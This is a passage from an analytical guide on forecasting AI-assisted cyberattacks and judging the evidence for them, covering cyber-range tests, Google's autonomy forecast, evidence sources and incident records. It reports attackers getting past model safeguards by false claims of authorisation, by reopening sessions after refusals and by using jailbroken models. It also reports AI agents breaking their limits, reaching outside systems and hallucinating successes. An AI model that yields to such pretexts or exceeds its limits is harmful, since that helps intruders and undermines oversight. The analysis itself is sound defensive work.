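- **Task:** which part of the attack the AI will do. "AI-assisted" could mean translating an email or running an entire intrusion, and a forecast that covers both can hardly fail.
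- **Target conditions:** what kind of organisation the attackers will hit, and how well it defends itself. Otherwise a break-in at a dentist's office could confirm a forecast that everyone took to be about banks.
- **Observable:** the recorded fact that would confirm the prediction or count against it. "Attacks will become more sophisticated" has none, so two people could study the same incidents and never agree on whether it came true.
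- **Source:** whose records will settle the matter. The FBI and the Anti-Phishing Working Group gave different pictures of phishing in 2023, so a forecaster who picks the source afterwards can also pick the answer.
- **Baseline:** what would happen without the AI capability. If attacks were already rising by 20% a year (an invented figure), another 20% rise is no evidence that AI did anything. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also want evaluators to compare models with the tools that attackers already have.
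- **Deadline:** when the attacks must have happened, and when somebody will count them. Without a deadline, a forecast that hasn't come true can always come true later. The second date matters because investigators often publish their findings months after an attack.
- **Probability:** a number. A forecaster who writes that something "may" happen is right whatever happens, and nobody can apply a scoring rule to the word "likely".

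It also helps to state what would void the prediction. For example, if a prediction assumes that a certain model will be on sale and the developer withdraws that model, the prediction hasn't been tested.

### From a cyber range to a prediction

AISI's first test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones shows how to fill in the fields. The model finished 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave it access to the simulated company network at the start and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

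AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the test range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

The missing penalty for failure makes a big difference. Suppose an attacker has five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success. If failing has no consequences, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Now suppose that half of all failed attempts alert a defender who locks the attacker out for good (an invented figure). Each attempt then has a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) of failing without a lockout. The attacker's overall chance of success falls to 0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴), or 46%, just over half of what it was without the penalty.

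Here is a narrow prediction that fits what AISI tested. The figures for company size, cases and probability are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Criminals who already have a way into the victim's network |
| Model access | Ordinary customers can buy access to a model that finishes The Last Ones in at least 3 of 10 attempts; void if no such model is on sale throughout 2027 |
| Task | Getting from first access to control of the whole network, with the AI choosing and carrying out every step |
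| Target conditions | Companies with fewer than 250 staff and nobody monitoring the network |
| Observable | Investigators find a completed takeover and records showing that no person chose the steps |
| Source | The case files of one named incident-response company, which investigates about 200 such break-ins a year |
| Baseline | 2 cases a year |
| Deadline | Break-ins during 2027, counted on 30 June 2028 |
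| Probability | 65% that the company finds at least 8 cases |

If the company finds 7 cases, the prediction has failed, even though 7 is well above the baseline. The forecaster can still learn from how close the prediction was.

The 3 successes in 10 attempts show roughly how often the model succeeds once somebody uses it in the right conditions. To arrive at 65%, the forecaster also has to judge how many criminals will try, how often safeguards will stop them and whether investigators will be able to tell that AI was involved.

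The test doesn't support a broader prediction, such as that AI models will be able to break into most companies without human help by the end of 2027. The model started inside the network, so it didn't have to break in, and it faced no defenders. AISI also ran all ten attempts on the same network, so the results give some idea of how reliably the model can defeat that network, but almost no information about what share of other networks it could defeat.

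Later tests justify widening the prediction one field at a time. For example, the Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy, which had automated protection software but no security team responding to intruders. Their success is a reason to consider including targets with such software, but not yet targets with such a team.

Failed tests need the same care. Mythos Preview initially failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that such systems were safe for now, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before its skill with industrial equipment could be tested. A newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

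The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. If both versions succeeded 45% of the time, a gap of three or more would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that range before. Since both versions have the same name, a forecaster should also record which one was tested.

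### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of effect

AISI's estimates of how fast models' time horizons grow are forecasts about test results. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon after *m* months is:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(*m*/*d*)

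AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a horizon of 16 minutes. If that doubles every 8 months, it reaches about 45 minutes after a year, compared with about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months. After two years, the estimates are about 2 hours and 9 hours, so a modest-looking revision to the doubling time makes a large difference to a long-range forecast.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon did much better than even the faster of the two estimates predicted. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying it was unclear whether this was "an isolated break" or a new, faster trend. These results don't provide a reliable new doubling time because both models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's collection.

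These forecasts can be checked, because AISI could prove them wrong by testing the next model, but they aren't forecasts about attacks. Suppose the hardest step in some type of attack takes an expert 10 hours (an invented figure). If models' reliable horizon doubles twice, from 1 hour to 4, they probably still can't do that step. Two more doublings bring the horizon to 16 hours, and the step may suddenly become easy. Steady progress in tests can therefore have no effect on attacks for a long time and then a sudden large one. There may also be no jump, because something else is holding attackers back.

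Cost is one such obstacle. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google's Threat Intelligence Group as calling the cost of premium models and computing power "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. If cost is what limits attackers, a forecaster who learns that the doubling time is 4.7 months rather than 8 should revise the forecast of capability but barely change the forecast of attacks. Cheaper models or a thriving trade in stolen accounts would be better reasons to revise the forecast of attacks.

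### Google's forecast of autonomous attacks

Google has made a forecast about attackers themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 16 November 2026. OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that Google expects AI agents to attack with almost no human intervention in one to three months, and fully autonomously in three to six. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* gives only the three-to-six-month forecast and describes the expected attacks as "sophisticated".

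The sentences the press quotes from the report are more cautious than the headlines. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the analysts as writing "we suspect these operations will continue to move further along the autonomous scale". That sentence gives no date or probability, and the phrase that follows it, "approaching fully agentic intrusions", doesn't mean reaching them. The dates may come from a chart in the report that Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reproduces under the caption "LLM maturity timeline". Anyone who wants to score Google's predictions should use the chart's exact labels, since a press paraphrase can easily drop or add a qualification.

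Counting from publication, the one-to-three-month window runs from 16 December 2026 to 16 February 2027, and the three-to-six-month window runs from 16 February to 16 May 2027. But it is unclear what has to happen by those deadlines.

Google's forecast could be read as having come true before Google made it. The same report describes a system that found flaws, wrote exploits and launched them with no human involved, and Google announced the findings under the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*. Yet Google's analysts had just rated the threat at Stage 5, which still involves at least one human operator. The most natural reading is that Google had seen AI automate the break-in and was forecasting the automation of whole attacks. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, described the case similarly in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying the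 attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in.

These definitions would make the forecast checkable:

| Forecast | Attack must happen by | Judged on | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no human involvement | 16 February 2027 | 16 August 2027 | A real attack, from finding the victim to theft or damage, in which a person intervened at most once after starting it |
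| Fully autonomous | 16 May 2027 | 16 November 2027 | The same, with no human intervention after the start |

A person can still choose the overall goal, pay for the servers and spend the proceeds. If "fully autonomous" also required the AI to choose its own goal, the forecast would be about AI systems that turn against their users, which is a different problem. Attacks by researchers and accidents during tests wouldn't count, because Google's forecast is about hostile groups. GTG-1002's campaign wouldn't have counted under either definition, because people set its strategy and directed the final theft.

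The judging dates are six months after the deadlines because evidence arrives late. Google's September report, for example, included a case its investigators had worked on between April and June. If nobody has documented a qualifying attack by the judging date, the forecast has failed. If investigators find a completed attack but can't tell whether a person was steering it, the result should be recorded as unresolved. An attack that qualifies before the start of a period meets the deadline, but it would show that progress was faster than Google expected.

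If nobody found the predicted attacks, the result would be hard to interpret. The attack tools that Google studied leave plenty of traces, but Help Net Security quotes Google's researchers as expecting "increased stealth" as the tools improve. If they are right, the attacks that would confirm the forecast will be harder to find.

Google shouldn't be the only judge, either. It made the forecast, it holds much of the evidence, and its announcement of the findings also advertises a product, Google AI Threat Defense. Confirmation from the victim or an independent investigator would be more convincing.

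Google also gave no probability, so readers can't tell how much a miss should count against it. A miss should make people trust Google's forecasts considerably less if it was 95% sure, but would be unremarkable if it was 55% sure. Readers can assign their own probabilities before the deadline, though these would test their own judgement, not Google's. The evidence is moving in the forecast's favour. In September 2026, according to Help Net Security, Google's analysts had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, but ten weeks later they reported AI finding and exploiting flaws without a human.

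Even if the prediction clearly came true, that wouldn't show much about harm. A single attack by a fully autonomous system on a neglected website would fulfill it, although the victim might lose nothing of value. To forecast an effect, Google would have to predict something like the share of break-ins its investigators will trace to such systems, or how much more money victims will lose because of them.

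## Collecting evidence of AI use in real attacks

Judging Google's forecast requires finding a real attack, establishing that an AI model took part, and working out how often a person stepped in. No single kind of record covers all three. An AI company can read what a user asked its model to do, but often can't see what happened to the victim. The victim may know what the attackers stole but not whether a person or a model issued the commands.

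### Provider logs

Provider logs contain users' requests, the model's answers and, when the model works as an agent, the commands it issued. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, calls them the clearest and most detailed source on AI use in attacks. The logs show for certain that somebody used AI, but the provider has to infer that the user was an attacker, which is hard because security professionals also ask models to break into systems. Cisco Talos found that attackers often got past a model's safeguards simply by claiming to own the equipment.

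GTG-1002 told Claude a similar story, posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until Anthropic published its report in mid-November. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* reports that the attackers got into a "small number" of their targets.

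Outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure without the logs. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database reports that outside researchers were much more measured about the discovery's significance. Sharma, in *The First AI-Powered Cyberattack*, noted that no government or independent researcher had publicly confirmed who the attackers were.

It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Check Point, a security company, found that Claude Code generated and ran about three-quarters of the commands on the compromised computers in an attack on nine Mexican government agencies. Commands can be counted, but "work" is vaguer, and a person's single decision about whom to attack may matter more than a thousand commands.

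Provider logs don't cover attackers who run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. The logs are also incomplete when an attacker uses models from several companies. The attacker in the Mexican case used Claude to break in and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, so each company had logs of only part of the attack. AI companies also decide for themselves which cases to publish.

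### Incident response and forensics

People who investigate break-ins work from the victim's side, using records of logins, commands and network traffic, plus any files the attackers left behind. Their evidence of the break-in is usually good, but they may have to infer AI use from clues such as inhuman speed, which ordinary scripts can also produce.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more evidence than most. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, says that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Its investigators combined their own logs with the agents' logs, which they recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a launchpad. A separate threat intelligence team found two public repositories where the agents had stored files. It retrieved 510 of the 544 objects there, but an investigator with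 only those objects would have seen 8 hours and 36 minutes, or 8%, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline about two weeks after the attack, which is unusually quick and open. Normally only the victim and perhaps an incident-response company hold the evidence, and they don't have to publish it. Many investigations also stop before anyone works out whether AI was involved. attacksurfaceai cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

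### Malware and attackers' servers

Some malware contains direct evidence of AI use, such as a request to an AI model in the program itself, which leaves an analyst little to infer. For example, Google describes a malware family called HONESTCUE that asks the Gemini model to write code during an attack.

It is harder to tell whether somebody used AI to write the malware. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) describes an exploit that Google attributed to AI partly because it contained explanatory comments like those in a tutorial. Such comments are reasonable evidence, but people write them too, and an attacker can delete them.

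Attackers sometimes make investigators' work much easier by leaving their own servers or files open to the internet. These can contain the prompts, the model's replies and a list of victims. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes three cases that the company Gambit Security published in August 2026, and they show how much "used AI" can vary:

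- **A ransomware operator** ran Claude Code inside the networks of six organisations in late June. At one victim, he or she asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them. Claude also copied out a compressed database. When it refused to continue at another victim, the operator opened a new session, claimed to have authorisation, and got the help.
- **Zerofot**, a credential-theft operation, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to build a scanner that searched the internet for exposed passwords and keys. It collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 machines in seven weeks.
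- **RAGE**, a program that breaks into servers to mine cryptocurrency, appears to be largely AI-written. It also consults a DeepSeek model while it runs, for advice on managing the hijacked machines.

AI shouldn't be credited with all 2,975 of Zerofot's credentials, because a person could have written a scanner without it. The ransomware case is better evidence of AI making decisions during an attack. In that case, Claude tried to change the firewall settings at an Australian energy utility and the firewall became unreachable, a mistake the victim might never have understood from its own logs.

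Attackers' servers can also record failed attempts, which victims' reports usually omit. In September 2026, attackers used Cairn, an open-source system for directing AI agents, against universities in East Asia. Amazon found the attackers' server unprotected. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that the agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program within 11 minutes. They also worked on one database for about 16 hours, taking 148 actions, but never gained control of it. On another machine, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations, and none worked.

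Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched the attacks live after finding about two dozen other Cairn servers that criminals had left exposed. The most prolific attacker had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. Fagerland put the cost at about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

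This is excellent evidence about careless attackers, but it leaves out those who secure their servers, who may well be more skilled. Investigators also have to check the agents' claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that agents running on ARTEX, another attack tool, sometimes hallucinate successes. Reuters checked the agents' claims about the Cairn attacks by identifying and contacting victims. Several confirmed an incident, but Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker took.

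The delay between an attack and its public reporting varies. Amazon reported on a Russian-speaking criminal's campaign within days of its last recorded activity on 18 February 2026. The criminal had used AI to get into more than 600 network security devices in 55 countries. Amazon found AI-written attack plans on an open server, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026). The Cairn attack on the universities took about two months to become public.

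### The FBI's alert on ARTEX

Government alerts combine evidence from several kinds of source. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, which was released in July as a tool for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Its agents then look for weaknesses and exploit them.

Attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, so the FBI's alert came about three months after the earliest known misuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also reported that attackers' ARTEX installations mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI would miss most of this activity even if they searched their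 own logs perfectly.

Readers can easily count the same evidence twice. The FBI wrote that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* traces that number to the security company Censys, which had published a count of 1,465 on 5 November. About 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. So the FBI's figure doesn't independently confirm Censys's, and neither figure is a count of attacks.

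The existence of a tool is even weaker evidence that attackers use it. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 open-source AI attack tools, of which only 14 have turned up in real attacks and 7 in confirmed breaches.

### Criminal forums

Forums and marketplaces show what criminals want, what they pay for and what they think of it. Dupont and colleagues collected criminals' conversations about AI between January and July 2025. According to attacksurfaceai's summary of the study, the criminals debated which models to adopt but generally doubted that AI was much use for attacks. GTG-1002's campaign came about two months after the study period ended. The criminals may have been right about their own work, but their opinions were a poor guide to what a well-organised group could already do.

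Sellers also lie about which models they use. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal AI service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models that had been jailbroken, meaning that someone had bypassed their safeguards. An analyst who believed the advertisement would record the wrong model.

The number of forum posts can also mislead about how much attackers use AI. Flashpoint, which monitors these forums, counted more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026. That total includes advertisements, and a post does not necessarily correspond to an attack.

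Prices are probably more useful. Help Net Security reports that underground shops resell stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. A sustained fall in those prices would be a reason to expect more attacks.

Posts appear immediately, sometimes before any attack, but studying them carefully takes months. Security companies hold much of the material, and the most capable attackers rarely discuss their methods where strangers can read them.

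### Decoy systems

A honeypot is a fake system set up to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so its operator can treat nearly every visit as suspicious and record everything the visitor does.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of honeypots. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that AWS presented a study of its data on 3 December 2026. One decoy imitated a server that offers tools to AI agents. One of the tools handed out fake cloud credentials. A visitor read the tool descriptions and correctly used the credentials tool within 348 milliseconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

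Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) explains how AWS concluded that the visitor was an AI agent. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have mistyped something. A script written in advance could have worked as quickly, but it couldn't have used tools that its author had never seen. The visitor also tried five ways of extracting data, changing its approach after each failure. About a quarter of its actions came within half a second of the previous one, and its longest pauses, which lasted 30 to 68 seconds, came when it was changing strategy.

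AWS has only moderate confidence in this conclusion. It rules out a person typing or a simple script, but a person might still have been supervising the agent and directing it during the pauses.

The method would be riskier if it were used as an automatic detector. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 visits comes from an AI agent, and that a detector flags every agent but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other visits (invented figures). In a million visits, it would flag 100 agents and about 1,000 other visitors, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

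The number of clear cases also looks small relative to the volume of data. MadPot records about two billion interactions a day, and from a year of data Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) describes this one autonomous intrusion attempt and one criminal using a team of agents. These cases are illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

The study's most quoted figure is for attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software, which rose roughly 800%, from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. These are attacks *on* AI systems, and anyone could have launched them with or without AI, so they don't show how many attackers use it.

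Occasionally a honeypot obtains much better evidence. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent requests containing their own working records to Amazon's MadPot decoys, which imitated AI services, so Amazon didn't have to infer AI use from timing. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the records revealed a campaign to steal keys for AI services, and that the agents used the stolen keys to pay for more stealing. The records named hundreds of targets, but the agents hadn't necessarily broken into all of them.

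Honeypots miss attackers who choose their victims in advance or get in by deceiving an employee. Honeypot operators see an attack as it happens, but the public may wait months for an account.

### Records of exploited vulnerabilities

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It sets federal agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw and notes whether ransomware groups have used it. According to Ankura, CISA has listed eleven flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software since November 2021, and seven of them have been used in ransomware attacks.

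The catalogue doesn't record whether the attackers used AI, so analysts have to combine it with another source. One of the flaws in the ARTEX agents' captured records affects Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* notes that CISA listed this flaw in May 2025, about 17 months before the agents tried it. Since somebody was already exploiting the flaw when CISA listed it, analysts can't treat the listing as a sign of AI use.

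CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has noticed attackers exploiting it. Techzine's *Citrix and Cisco attacks discovered via Amazon honeypot* reports that MadPot recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix's networking equipment before the flaw was public. CISA marked the flaw as exploited some time after Citrix had released a patch. The catalogue also misses attacks that need no software flaw, including the campaign against 600 devices, which relied on weak passwords.

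Published exploits are poor evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw. After PHP's developers patched two flaws in the programming language on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. Google's analysts describe a flood of such AI-generated code. Counting it would measure how easily people can generate exploits that look real.

### The sources compared

| Source | How analysts infer AI use | Attackers it misses | Delay before publication | Who holds it |
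|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Certain; they must infer that the user is an attacker | Users of self-hosted models or other companies' models | About two months for GTG-1002 | AI companies |
| Incident response | Speed, behaviour, files left behind | Those whom nobody notices or fully investigates | Two weeks at Hugging Face; often never published | Victims and their investigators |
| Malware and attackers' servers | Calls to a model, saved prompts, style of code | Those who secure their servers and clean up their code | Days to about three months | Security companies |
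| Criminal forums | What people say and sell | Those who keep quiet | None for posts, months for studies | Monitoring companies |
| Honeypots | Timing, adaptability, captured records | Those who pick specific victims | About a week to a year | Operators of the decoys |
| Exploited flaws | Only by combining with another source | Those who use stolen passwords or deception | Days to weeks after exploitation | Public, in CISA's case |

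The best evidence combines two of these sources, ideally one from the attacker's side and one from the victim's. Hugging Face's investigators did this, and so did Reuters when it contacted the companies named in the Cairn records.

### Grading the evidence

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, runs *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected AI use. On 17 November 2026, it contained 289 incidents, each with one of three grades. The examples in the table apply his definitions to cases in this section and aren't his own gradings.

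| Grade | Requirement | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI company, victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used, with evidence such as logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model | 146 | Gambit's ransomware operator |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as AI-written code | 110 | The exploit with tutorial-style comments |
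| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 | A criminal boasting on a forum |

A single organisation can confirm an incident, so "confirmed" is weaker here than it sounds. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers. Even if all 57 are among the 146 confirmed incidents, the other 89 don't have a second independent publisher. GTG-1002 counts as confirmed based on Anthropic's logs, but an analyst can accept that Claude took part and still doubt the 80% to 90% figure.

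Another 31 incidents are known only through an incident database. These need particular care, because a database may add labels without adding evidence. For example, MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify reports that people submitted to the AI Incident Database.

Miessler also sorts incidents by how much of the attack the AI ran. The AI assisted a human in 197 incidents, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran on its own in 25. It was semi-autonomous or ran on its own in none of the 27 incidents from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to mid-November. These are counts of published reports, so they can't by themselves show how much attackers' behaviour has changed.

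Some of the incidents are scams rather than network intrusions. All five from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, and one of those is a fake kidnapping. Anyone checking a prediction about intrusions needs to filter out such scams first. Saving a dated copy of the data is also wise, because published totals vary. Miessler's newsletter of 18 November gave 286 incidents, three fewer than the database's edition dated the day before.

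### How to write an incident record

Analysts who build their own records should decide the rules before they start collecting, because most of the choices below can change the totals.

Miessler counts each operation as one incident, which is a sensible default. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, carried out mostly with ARTEX. These attacks could be counted as one incident or more than 90, so the record should count them as one and list the number of victims in a separate field. Accidents belong in a separate list. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that US agencies published guidance in October 2026 that distinguishes attacks from "control incidents", in which an AI agent breaks its limits without anyone telling it to. The Hugging Face break-in would go in the list of accidents.

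**Dates.** The record should include the dates the attack began and ended, and the date it was first reported. Sorting by report date would put GTG-1002's September campaign in November, and a correct forecast with a deadline could then be scored as wrong.

Coders should trace each article to its original evidence and merge those that share it, so that they don't count the same attack more than once. For example, the AI Incident Database links dozens of press articles to the GTG-1002 case, and nearly all of them rest on Anthropic's report. Matching victims, dates and servers is safer than matching names, because analysts often use different names for the same group. Microsoft attributes the October attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise to a group it calls Storm-0940, which other analysts call CovertNetwork-1658 or ORB07. Companies also share data with each other. Anthropic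 gave Verizon some of the results from its study of 832 banned accounts for Verizon's annual report on breaches, so those accounts appear in two publications.

**Evidence grade.** Coders should separately grade the claims that AI took part, that it acted autonomously, that a particular group was responsible, and that the attack caused harm. A single grade for the whole incident would hide differences in how well each claim is supported. Zeltser, in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, explains that analysts identify attackers from evidence such as their choice of victims, tools and infrastructure. This evidence can be strong when the evidence of AI use is weak, and the reverse.

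**Model.** Only 119 of Miessler's 289 incidents have a named model. Coders should record the model version, how it was identified, and whether the attacker used more than one model. Guessing the model would make any later comparison with its test results unreliable.

Coders can rate autonomy on the 0 to 4 scale for single actions, as long as they also record which actions succeeded. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker whose autonomous AI attacks all failed, while the hacker's manual attacks succeeded and stole data. If coders recorded only "autonomous, data stolen", they would wrongly attribute the theft to the AI.

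**Outcome.** "Hit 2,250 organisations" could mean anything from a failed login to severe damage, so the coder should record how many organisations the attackers targeted, how many they got into, how many lost data or suffered damage, and the size of the losses.

News reports on the ConnectWise attack differ about what the FBI's alert said. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA report that, according to the alert, the attack gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 customer environments. *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (News, 2026) quotes the FBI as writing "attempted authentication", which means only that the attackers tried to log in. *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (iAfrica) adds that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, about 7% of those the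 attackers tried.

Accounts of Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that also used ARTEX, differ even more. iAfrica reports more than 200 targets, at least nine of them compromised, whereas The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike. Until somebody checks CrowdStrike's own wording, the record should include both counts of compromised targets and mark the outcome as disputed.

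Here is a filled-in record for the prolific Cairn attacker whom Fagerland watched:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One operation by one Chinese-speaking criminal |
| Attack dates | From 25 September 2026; still running in mid-October |
| First report | 19 October 2026 |
| Sources merged | NorForge's report, Reuters' review of the same server data, victims' statements |
| Evidence that AI took part | Confirmed: the investigator watched the agents at work |
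| Model | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code; versions unknown |
| Autonomy | 3: the person named the goal and preferred tactics, and the agents chose and carried out the steps |
| Outcome | More than 1,200 sites attacked, more than 100 broken into; data theft unknown |
| Evidence of outcome | Confirmed for a few victims; otherwise from the attacker's own records |

If more victims come forward, the coder should add the new figures with a date and keep the old ones. Anyone who later scores a forecast can then see what was known on the day the forecast was due to be judged.

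## Correcting for unseen attacks and for other causes

Even careful records include only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about. Miessler's database, *AI Hacking Incidents*, has 80 incidents from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. Attackers may have started using AI far more, but investigators may also have got better at spotting it. Some of these attackers might also have attacked without AI.

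Analysts can miss AI-assisted attacks that happened, and they can also credit AI with changes it didn't cause. These errors need separate corrections, since even a complete list of AI-assisted attacks wouldn't show how many of them depended on AI.

### From reported attacks to real ones

An AI-assisted attack gets into a public database only if somebody detects it, recognises that AI took part, and publishes the fact:

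reported attacks = real attacks × chance of detection × chance that investigators recognise AI use × chance of publication

The visibility of AI-assisted attacks is the chance that victims detect an attack, times the chance that investigators recognise AI in a detected attack, times the chance that somebody publishes a recognised case. If those chances are 50%, 40% and 50% (invented figures), visibility is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, so there are ten real attacks for every reported one.

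Small improvements add up quickly. If detection and publication each rise to 63% and recognition rises to 50%, visibility doubles to about 20%.

The table applies this to the database, using invented visibility figures. The figure for 2025 is 10%, which would mean 800 real attacks that year.

| Visibility in 2026 | Real attacks in 2026, to 17 November | Compared with 800 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,540 | More than four times as many |
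| 10% | 1,770 | More than twice as many |
| 20% | 885 | 11% more |
| 25% | 708 | 12% fewer |

So the same 177 reports are compatible with an explosion of attacks or with a slight decline. (The 2026 figures cover only 321 days. If reports continued at the same pace, the 20% row would reach about 1,000 attacks for the full year, roughly a quarter more than in 2025.)

Counting more reports doesn't solve this. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), a statistical study of problems that residents report, proves that the number of observed incidents alone isn't enough to determine both how often incidents happen and how readily people report them. Twenty reports could come from 100 attacks if 20% were reported, or from 40 attacks if 50% were.

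Evidence about visibility has to come from another source, such as attackers' own records. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators find 20 exposed attacker servers, each revealing a different operation, and only 3 of those operations had already appeared in public reports. Visibility without the servers was then about 15% for operations of that kind. It would probably be lower for attackers who secure their servers.

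Whether the public learns of AI's part in an attack can depend heavily on luck. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a man who ran Claude Code and Codex from a server he had broken into. The server's owner happened to know people at OALABS, a malware research group, and gave them the attacker's working folder, which contained more than 1,000 AI sessions. If the attacker had used a different server, the public might never have heard that AI was involved.

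Counts also rise when people start looking. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic initially found three incidents in which Claude had got into outside organisations' systems. A chart by date of discovery would show a burst of incidents in July 2026, although they had happened earlier. These were accidents rather than attacks, but attack counts can be distorted in the same way.

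Miessler built his database in the few weeks before 18 November 2026, so he collected the earlier years' reports in retrospect. He may have missed old reports that were hard to find, which would exaggerate the growth. But the attacks of 2026 have had less time to become public, which would understate it.

A second database, the Orca AI Incident Archive, also grew, but partly because people are writing more about AI agents. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that the archive had 121 records for 2025 and 232 for roughly the first nine months of 2026. The archive covers AI agents' security in general. Of its 354 records, 85 are research items, 70 are about policy, and only 127 involve confirmed harm.

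### Attacks that nobody has published yet

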